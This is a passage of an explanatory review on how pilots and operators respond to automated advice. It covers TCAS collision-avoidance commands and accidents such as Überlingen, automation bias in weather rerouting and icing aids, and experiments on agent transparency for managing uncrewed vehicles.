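The wording of a command also affects how pilots respond. TCAS version 7.0 used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend less steeply. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who responded by climbing much faster and nearly caused a collision. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists such unintended opposite responses among the reasons for version 7.1, which replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

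### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled from a centre in Zurich. Learmount and Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describe the sequence of events captured by flight recorders and air traffic control tapes.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
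|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, and they begin to do so without replying |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend; the 757 crew obey |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tu-154 crew acknowledge it and keep descending |
| 13 | The 757 crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
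| 8 | TCAS commands the Tu-154 to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tu-154 crew had heard the TCAS command to climb. One of them pointed it out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. In the 757, TCAS strengthened its command to descend, and the crew increased their descent rate to about 2,600 feet a minute. About two seconds before the impact, someone in that cockpit pushed the control column fully forward.

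Either the controller's instruction to descend or the TCAS command to climb would probably have kept the Tu-154 clear of the 757 on its own. The Tu-154 had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed safely below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If the Tu-154 had climbed as TCAS commanded, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tu-154 followed the controller while the 757 followed TCAS, and both descended. Nobody was in a position to see this conflict in time, because the controller had given the first instruction before TCAS issued any command, the Tu-154 crew never reported their TCAS command, and the 757 crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it.

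TCAS could also have reversed the commands once both aircraft were descending, but it did not. EUROCONTROL lists flaws in the reversal logic as another problem with version 7.0. The FAA says version 7.1 better handles "vertical chase" situations, in which two aircraft climb or descend together.

### Whose instruction prevails

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, blamed the Überlingen collision on shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguities in the procedures for using TCAS. A EUROCONTROL safety bulletin (2002), published the same month as the collision, described a similar conflict between two aircraft flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. When they were less than five nautical miles apart, a busy controller told one of them, a Boeing 737, to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS commanded the other, an ATR 72, to descend too.

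The BFU report concludes that the only acceptable procedure is for the crew to follow the command immediately and then report it to the controller. It argues that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. The second argument is especially strong because the commands come in pairs, so a crew that decides for itself undermines the calculation behind the other crew's command.

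The rule is now much clearer. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office FOCA, states that pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. Under the FAA manual text reproduced by Angle of Attack, controllers are not responsible for standard separation once an avoidance manoeuvre begins. They become responsible again when the aircraft is back on its assigned altitude and course, when they have issued new instructions, or when the crew report that the manoeuvre is over.

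Pilots still have some discretion. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1*, a European safety bulletin, recommends that flight manuals require an immediate response "unless doing so would jeopardize the safe operation of the aircraft". Londner and Moss note that US crews may also decline to respond when they have definitely seen the aircraft that triggered the command and can keep clear of it. The European bulletin treats this exception more cautiously, asking companies that hold design approvals for TCAS installations to check whether the flight manuals accept seeing the traffic as a reason not to respond.

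### How often pilots comply

Twenty years after Überlingen, many pilots still did not respond exactly as the designers assumed, but estimates of the problem's size depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these from radar data because of the type of command. They compared aircraft's vertical speeds with the commands using their original method, which covered the other 1,032 commands, and a revised method, which covered 894.

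| Response after eight seconds | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The original method classifies responses mainly by the aircraft's final vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS commands it to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and levels off at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute at the end of the eight-second assessment period. The original method can therefore count a correct response as an opposite one. The revised method allows for the reaction time and the aircraft's initial vertical speed, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

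Many of the responses that seemed to oppose a command were late. For commands to stop climbing, the original method classed 42% of responses as opposite after eight seconds, 22% after 12 and 14% after 16, although the later figures cover only commands that lasted that long. The revised method better reflects what pilots were trying to do. Pilots' and controllers' federations had already publicised the 34% figure in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and it makes outright disobedience look far more common than it probably is.

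The revised figures are still worrying. Pilots did best with commands to level off, following 62% to 69% of them. After eight seconds, they were following only 29% of climb commands and 34% of descend commands, and most of their other responses were weak or absent. The few close encounters in the data suggest that following the commands matters. Aircraft that followed a descend command passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 295 feet after a weak response and 60 feet after an opposite one. These averages come from only four, 12 and two cases respectively, and they use the original method.

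American data show a similar pattern with a looser test. Londner and Moss studied 80,955 encounters, mostly near large airports, and counted a response if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded to 56% of climb and descend commands. They responded to 29% of commands that required reversing an existing climb or descent, and to 7% of those received while approaching parallel runways, where a climb usually means abandoning the landing.

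Not every ignored command put people in danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of commands came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots who can see that the other aircraft is where it should be have some reason to ignore the command. But simulations in the same study showed that treating every pilot as equally likely to respond can underestimate the risk of collision, because pilots were often less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

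The reason pilots give most often for not following a command is that they had sighted the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary of a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, attributes 45% of unfollowed commands to this. The pilots' answers imply that about 11% of commands were not followed. This is much lower than the radar figures suggest, perhaps because pilots do not remember a slow or weak response as a failure to comply. The summary gives the share of commands not followed as 15%, but that is the share of pilots with recent TCAS experience who reported at least one unfollowed command.

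Pilots' sightings of other aircraft cannot explain every unfollowed command. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 46% of the unfollowed commands came below 3,000 feet, where pilots can often see other aircraft, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor responses at high altitude. OPSGROUP, a pilots' organisation, says some crews worry that a heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude cannot climb as commanded. It advises them to follow the command as far as they can, because a weak response is much safer than an opposite one. Guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny.

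Some commands also look wrong from the cockpit. In one European incident, the crew of a Boeing 777 ignored a command to descend because the other aircraft, a small business jet, was below them on the display. The jet was climbing, and the two passed about half a nautical mile apart horizontally and only 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. The command depended on where the jet would be several seconds later, which the crew could not easily see. There is little time to explain this during an emergency, so pilots have to learn it in training. Yet the survey found that pilots practised the less common commands, such as those to cross another aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. It also suggests that surprise commands in the simulator prepare pilots better than ones they know are coming.

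### ACAS X and automatic responses

The planned successor to TCAS II is ACAS X, a family of systems. TCAS II relies on fixed rules, while ACAS X uses probabilistic models of how an encounter may develop. ACAS X also receives the position and velocity that other aircraft broadcast, so it can estimate their direction of travel much better. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA simulation studies in which the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no operational system was in service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

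ACAS X still gives pilots one command at a time. Issuing fewer unnecessary commands might make them more willing to obey, but it cannot make them react faster. Londner and Moss suggest that designers should also consider how likely pilots are to follow each command. A command to climb may be better if pilots are much more likely to follow it, even if descending would be slightly safer in theory.

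Some Airbus aircraft can execute the command automatically through the autopilot, so the manoeuvre does not have to wait for the pilots to react. The pilots can take over if they disagree. 50 Sky Shades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the manufacturer added this feature partly because pilots might respond too slowly or incorrectly. If the pilots do nothing, an aircraft with ordinary TCAS continues on its existing path, while one with automatic execution makes the avoidance manoeuvre. This makes a surprised or hesitant crew much less dangerous, but a crew who wrongly trust a controller's instruction or their own eyes can still override the system. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate aircraft with this feature from those without it.

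### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River at about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS II was working and gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no command because TCAS II blocks commands when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet.

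Designers had introduced the limit to prevent nuisance alerts, because early systems issued commands to landing aircraft in response to aircraft waiting on the ground. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such alerts easier to prevent, but nobody had lowered the limit. The system therefore gave only a status alert while the pilots were making a difficult night turn towards the runway. They had to find a dim helicopter against the city lights, and the NTSB concluded that they did not detect it until about one second before the impact.

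The helicopter had no built-in collision warning system. Its crew carried tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the app's warning sounds. A controller told the crew to pass behind the jet 20 seconds before the collision, but one of the helicopter pilots briefly pressed the transmit switch at that moment and blocked the key words. The crew had said they could see the jet, but the NTSB found they had not positively identified it.

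The NTSB calculated that ACAS Xa would have alerted the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier. In simulations of the accident, a modified version that could issue commands at lower altitudes reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. This strongly supports reviewing the old altitude limit, but the benefit would depend on pilots obeying commands close to the ground, where they often don't. The limits of the warning systems were only a contributing factor, and the NTSB put most of the blame on the helicopter route's position near the runway approach, years of unheeded warnings, and heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

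Commands can be missing at higher altitudes too. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, 0.6% of those examined, in which TCAS reported being in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no commands. They think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Other aircraft still appear on the display in this mode, so pilots may not notice that they have lost the commands, which are the more important protection.

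### When one command is enough

Giving pilots a single command makes sense partly because they have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which is too little time to compare alternatives. The hazard is also unusually easy to model, because it depends on the paths of two aircraft over the next half-minute or so. An unnecessary command usually does little harm, since OPSGROUP puts most altitude changes at less than 500 feet. A single command is much less suitable for a reactor with a stuck valve, because the system's model of the plant may be wrong and a mistaken command could damage the core.

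Coordination is just as important, because if each crew could choose from a list, both might choose to descend. Giving each crew a single command lets them coordinate without speaking to each other, provided that both follow it. The design therefore includes training and a clear rule about whose instructions take priority. The Überlingen collision shows the danger of lacking such a rule, and the radar data show that crews do not always respond promptly even when the rule is clear.

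Pilots also need a way to refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft, and they must judge the command in the few seconds they have to follow it. (The next section covers experiments that test how well they do this when the advice is wrong. Some driverless cars, by contrast, can reject advice from humans.) Refusing makes most sense when the danger is one that TCAS does not model well, such as high ground ahead or an impending stall. The case for refusing is much weaker when pilots simply believe they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one or misjudging whether it is climbing, and they can't see which command TCAS has given the other crew.

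## Pilots given advice versus pilots given information

Many problems in flight, such as a line of storms across the route, leave the pilot several minutes to respond, so designers have more choice about what to display than they do for an imminent collision. A status display shows what is wrong and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows what to do. Either can help when it is correct, but their effects differ most when the displayed information or advice is wrong.

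### Rerouting around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One screen showed a map of the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the other compared fuel and arrival times for up to four routes.

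Ten pilots used each of three versions of the tool. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, timing and best altitudes. The constraints version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both features and, from the start of each case, also displayed a suggested route based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

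Everyone worked through the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many pilots out of ten made a particular choice on each flight.

| Flight | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Anything but the faster northern side | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
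| Albuquerque to New Orleans | The faster northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the Oakland flight, the computer's suggestions clearly helped. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, which tempted some pilots to go around that side, but headwinds there added about eight minutes to the flight and 3% to fuel use. Three of the pilots who sketched their own routes never looked at the wind map. The computer accounted for the wind, and nearly everyone who had its suggestions went north.

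On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched kept further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to how these pilots had to work. To choose the next leg, they zoomed in on the point where the shorter route turned back towards the destination, saw that it passed close to the forecast storm, and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable. The researchers had not predicted the difference, and they admit that they overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast much as the pilots did.

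That uncertainty mattered far more on the Cheyenne flight, which the researchers chose because the computer handled it badly. Storms covered a wide area and reached as high as 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could not fly above 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, even though they might grow and merge. A pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation would get a better route to the west.

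Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on a difference of three pilots. If the design had no effect, a split at least this uneven across the three groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

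The evidence about how the pilots reached their decisions is more convincing. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those with the constraints version, a statistically significant difference. But several of the pilots with the automatic version followed the same unhelpful sequence. They looked at the eastern suggestion, generated a western route, and rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then returned to the eastern route without asking whether the storms on either side might move or grow. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

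Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. The suggestion gave the pilots a plan to fall back on, and they judged it less strictly than the alternative route. This is still automation bias, because the weather display contained the evidence against the plan. But telling pilots to check more carefully might not fix it, since these pilots did check, but mostly checked the alternative.

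Making people do all the planning doesn't fully solve the problem either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked the best-looking next point each time, without comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) concludes from both groups that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation can change how they see the situation as well as how they compare solutions. Someone who has seen the machine's plan first is therefore no longer a fully independent check on it, which weakens a common argument for keeping a human in charge of a fallible tool.

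As one remedy, Layton and colleagues propose that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. Power-grid researchers have since developed a similar approach that presents a set of options without recommending one. Layton and colleagues also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they note that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

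The Albuquerque flight is another reason to show pilots more than one route. Going north saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way, and a third of the pilots thought the extra safety of the southern route was worth the added time and fuel. Neither choice was wrong, and a single recommendation would have made this trade-off for the pilots without showing it to them.

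### Status and command displays for icing

Ice on an aircraft can make either the wing or the tail stall. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but a tail stall requires pulling back on the controls. The wrong recovery can make the stall worse.

Pilots often have little information about ice on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots, conducted for a project to build an icing aid. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. They cannot see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wing. The aid would instead estimate the effect of the ice from changes in how the aircraft flies. It could still be wrong, because some atmospheric disturbances can reduce an aircraft's performance in a similar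 way.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting an icing aid's output. Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator also shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so pilots could check the display against some independent evidence.

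Pilots with either display did better than pilots with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They do not split these rates by display, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

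A likely reason is that a pilot who reads a wrong status message still has to work out what to do. A pilot who reads "tail" has to recall what a tail stall feels like and how to recover from it, and may notice in the process that the symptoms don't fit. The command "pull back" lets the pilot act without thinking about the tail. Skipping that reasoning also makes commands faster to follow, so designers can't easily keep the speed and remove the risk.

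The researchers' advice differs slightly between the two papers. Sarter and Schroeder favour status displays in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, say that a command may be better when the pilot must act immediately, even if it will sometimes be wrong. They say that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very harmful. This second version fits collision avoidance well. It is less helpful for icing, because a pilot must respond immediately to a stall near the ground, and a wrong response would also be very harmful.

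### What a recommendation is worth

The stall rates make it possible to estimate how reliable an icing aid must be before it does more good than harm. Let r be the share of icing encounters in which the aid is right. Let E_right and E_wrong be the stall rates after right and wrong information, and E_alone the rate with no aid. The expected stall rate with the aid is

r × E_right + (1 − r) × E_wrong

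At 70% reliability this comes to 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%. The rate with no aid was 30%, so on these figures an aid that is right 70% of the time causes more stalls than it prevents. The break-even reliability is

r = (E_wrong − E_alone) / (E_wrong − E_right) = (89 − 30) / (89 − 18) = 83%

These are rough figures from small groups, and they combine the two displays. A command display would probably need to be more reliable than 83%, and a status display could be less reliable.

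The result also depends on how often pilots catch the aid's errors. Suppose a pilot who catches an error ignores the aid and then stalls 30% of the time, the same rate as a pilot without an aid. The next table shows the expected number of stalls in 100 icing encounters if pilots caught none, half or all of the errors that misled pilots in the experiment.

| Reliability | No more errors caught | Half caught | All caught |
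|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39 | 30 | 22 |
| 80% | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| 90% | 25 | 22 | 19 |
| 99% | 19 | 18 | 18 |

At low reliability, most of the aid's value depends on pilots checking its recommendations. At 99%, checking hardly changes the average, and following every recommendation is reasonable. Between these levels, engineers could improve an aid and end up with more stalls if pilots respond by checking less. An aid that is right 80% of the time leads to 20 stalls if pilots catch all its errors, while one that is right 90% of the time leads to 25 if they catch no more than they did in the simulator. Pilots have good reason to check less, because checking takes effort and a better aid makes fewer errors to catch.

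Counting stalls treats every error as equally bad, which is too simple for rerouting. With the automatic version, four more pilots in ten took the faster side on the Oakland flight than with sketching, and three more in ten took the dangerous route on the Cheyenne flight. Let B be the benefit of avoiding the slower route and H the harm of taking the dangerous one. If those two flights are typical of good and bad suggestions, the suggestions are worth having when

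r × 0.4 × B > (1 − r) × 0.3 × H

If H is 100 times B, the computer's suggestions must be sound on about 98.7% of flights. The ratio of 100 is invented, and the difference of three pilots could be chance. Still, the calculation shows how a tool that improves most decisions can do more harm than good overall, because saving a few minutes and some fuel on each ordinary flight does not easily make up for one flight into a severe thunderstorm.

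### Do the results apply beyond pilots?

Laboratory experiments on military tasks showed a similar pattern. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in an air-defence task with help from an imperfect aid. The aid's errors hurt performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only supplied status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied reliability as well. Eighteen people matched friendly units with enemy targets, using either an aid that organised the information or one of three that also supported the decision. When the aids were right 80% of the time, their errors reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. Perhaps people trusted the more reliable decision aids enough to stop checking the underlying data, which would be the problem in the middle of the reliability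 table.

Information aids can also do harm. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) studied an aid that helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. Controllers found conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. There was a weak trend towards worse performance when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms. An aid that only reports problems can still mislead an operator who assumes that no alert means no problem.

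Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined such findings in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by degree, which rises as machines take over later stages of a task or more of the work within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance during automation failures got worse. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is also the difference between a status display and a command display.

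Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher they are, the harder they fall." The proposed explanation is that an operator who has less to do during normal operation pays less attention to the details, and then has to work out what is happening when the automation fails. If this is right, designers can't get the full benefit of high automation and also keep the operator fully prepared.

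Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the predicted trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. They argue that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex workplaces. Control-room operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can notice a mistake. They also supervise many automatic systems at once, so it is hard to assign the whole job a single degree of automation.

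Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and how it measured situation awareness. It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show one half of the trade-off, and it may have had too few participants to detect the other half. They also noted that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

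These serious criticisms weaken the evidence against the effect, but they don't show that it occurs in control rooms, and a meta-analysis dominated by simpler tasks can't establish how large it would be there. The icing experiment helps because it used professional pilots in a realistic simulator and still found that wrong advice made their performance much worse. However, its pilots had to respond quickly and had no control-room crew to question the display. The general warning about recommendations seems sound, but the size of the effect probably depends heavily on how much time and independent evidence people have.

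### AI support before the decision

Most of these experiments compare a recommendation with less help given at the same moment. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of AI support for pilots that also varied when the help arrived. The researchers interviewed a focus group of four pilots to check the scenarios, then tested 32 other professional pilots in a realistic setting.

One kind of support centred on a recommendation, which encourages pilots to start from the machine's answer and work backwards to check whether it fits the situation. The other helped pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, even when nothing was wrong, and left out recommendations to avoid biasing them. It was meant to let pilots reason forwards from the situation to a decision, as the sketching pilots had to in 1994, but without having to find every piece of information themselves.

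Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, although their forward reasoning could be disrupted. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should focus on helping them gather information quickly.

This is a promising solution to the problem on the Cheyenne flight, where the suggestion appeared on the screen before the pilots had assessed the weather. A pilot who already has a view of the situation may be better able to reject a bad recommendation. But faster decisions are an improvement only if they are also good, and adding a recommendation brings back the risk of automation bias. Researchers could test this directly by giving pilots the same wrong recommendation either at the start or after they had formed their own plan, and counting how many followed it in each case. Another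 possible remedy is transparency, which researchers have tested more thoroughly with uncrewed vehicles.

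## Choosing between two machine-made plans for uncrewed vehicles

A person in charge of several drones, boats and ground robots can't plan every route by hand. In IMPACT, a US Department of Defense research project, a planning program called an agent picks the vehicles and routes for each mission and offers two plans. It recommends Plan A and rates Plan B, the backup, slightly lower. Plan A is usually better, but the operator has to notice when information available only to the operator, such as an intelligence report, makes Plan B the right choice.

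Choosing between two plans resembles rerouting around a storm, but performance is much easier to measure because every mission has one right answer. Researchers can count correct acceptances (taking a good Plan A) separately from correct rejections (switching from a bad Plan A to Plan B). Rejecting a good plan is called disuse, and accepting a bad one is called misuse. If the agent is right in five missions out of eight, an operator who always clicks Plan A without reading anything will be right 62.5% of the time, so an explanation is useful only if operators who use it are right more often than that.

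### Three levels of explanation

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model of what the operator's screen should show. Its three levels are based on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The table applies these levels to an invented mission to inspect an unknown boat near a pier.

| Level | What the screen shows | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
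| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and proposed actions | "Plan A: send drone 2 to the north pier. Plan B: send patrol boat 3." |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the plan | "Arrival time has top priority. Drone 2 is the fastest vehicle with a working camera." |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | "Drone 2 arrives in 4 minutes, boat 3 in 9. Wind is unknown. The drone's time assumes light wind." |

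If a weather report then warns of strong gusts, an operator who has only the first message must remember that gusts slow small drones and guess whether the agent allowed for them. The third message lets the operator see that Plan A depends on an assumption the report contradicts.

An interface doesn't always need all three levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept more of the good plans and reject more of the bad ones. They don't expect it to raise trust in every case, because operators who can see that a planner is unreliable should trust it less.

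Extra information takes time to read, so many of the proposed designs use pictures. In one, a larger icon means a faster vehicle and a more solid icon means a more suitable one, so the operator can see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. Another shows fuel as a stack of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. Such codes are quick to read once learned, but they can clash. For example, the same 2014 report that uses opacity to show suitability also proposes using it to show uncertainty.

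Bare probabilities can also mislead. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead, though they acknowledge that research on displaying uncertainty has produced mixed findings.

### The base-defence experiments

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students commanded a simulated team of air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels, including some information about uncertainty. In each set, outside information such as the commander's intent made Plan A wrong in three missions.

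Performance improved as transparency increased. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews this and related projects, the students were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels. Their workload and response times did not rise. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons. Adding the forecasts improved performance little but increased trust, which is slightly worrying because trust should not rise much faster than the quality of people's decisions.

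Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. One display showed levels 1 and 2, another showed all three levels without uncertainty, and the third added uncertainty. Students in the first experiment had to compare pie charts one after another, but the redesigned screen showed both plans on the same scales for time, coverage, fuel and capability. Hollow circles marked uncertain values, and yellow text gave the reason for the uncertainty.

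Students again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. The 2018 review reports that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information increased with transparency, but *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, a discussion of two such studies, warns that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and usability. A drop in trust could be the correct response, because an operator who learns that an arrival time depends on a guess about the wind ought to rely on it less.

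These experiments provide the best evidence that explanations can help people reject bad plans, but the measure is coarse. Each student saw three bad plans per display, so rejecting one more would raise their correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The students also had a strong hint about when to doubt Plan A, because the news that made it wrong appeared on the same screen.

### When the agent makes the mistake

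Researchers at the University of Western Australia changed the source of the errors. Their agent, the Recommender, has access to all the relevant facts but sometimes omits one or miscalculates its effect. Participants choose between two vehicles by comparing their arrival time, their fuel use and how easily outsiders could detect them. Each criterion has a weight, and hazards such as storms can change a vehicle's scores.

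The most detailed display shows the Recommender's scores as bar charts, with a symbol for each hazard the Recommender counted. If the map shows a storm on a vehicle's path and the chart has no storm symbol, the Recommender left the storm out of its scores. Participants who reject every plan that contains an error will sometimes be wrong, because some errors are too small to change which vehicle is best.

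In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with the full display and half with a simple one that showed how the Recommender weighted the three criteria. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and students had 25 seconds to decide. With the full display, they accepted more good plans, made correct decisions faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. They did not reject more bad plans, even though the display contained the evidence against them. Each student saw about 25 bad plans with each display, which tests rejection much more reliably than three per display would.

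The paper nevertheless reports that students became better at telling good plans from bad. This is possible because of how signal detection theory measures the ability:

d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better display raises acceptance of good plans from 80% to 88% while people still accept 30% of bad ones. The score d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.70. Over 100 missions with 75 good plans and 25 bad ones, the operator rejects nine good plans instead of 15 but still accepts seven or eight bad ones, so the display improves efficiency but not safety. If accepting a bad plan could lose a vehicle, designers should check how often operators reject bad plans before they consider d′.

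Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had already found that the benefit depends on how often the agent is wrong. Their 193 participants used a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions and gave either a medium or a high level of detail. The high level, which added the hazards behind each score, eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable Recommender but did not reduce the extra misuse of the more reliable one.

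People probably checked the more reliable Recommender less, and an explanation can't reveal an error to someone who doesn't read it. A correct acceptance in this experiment also required participants to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The detailed display made that judgement easier, so some of the improvement may reflect better judgements of accuracy rather than better choices of plan.

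In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a similar task to study hurried decisions. Transparency again made people's use of the advice more accurate without raising their workload. But according to the 2024 paper's summary, the benefit came more from accepting good plans than from rejecting bad ones, and people became more inclined to agree with the advice. That inclination could lead a hurried operator to accept a bad plan.

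In another experiment, people checked the advice more often and rejected more bad advice when a mistake would be more serious. Greater transparency led them to check less and did not make their decisions more accurate. They may have relied on the explanation instead of checking, which is efficient if the explanation is sound but dangerous if it contains an error.

### Confidence labels and adjustable detail

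A simpler remedy is to show how confident the agent is. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had been taught meant 90% and 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students did use them, but when the label was "somewhat" they rejected more good plans as well as more bad ones.

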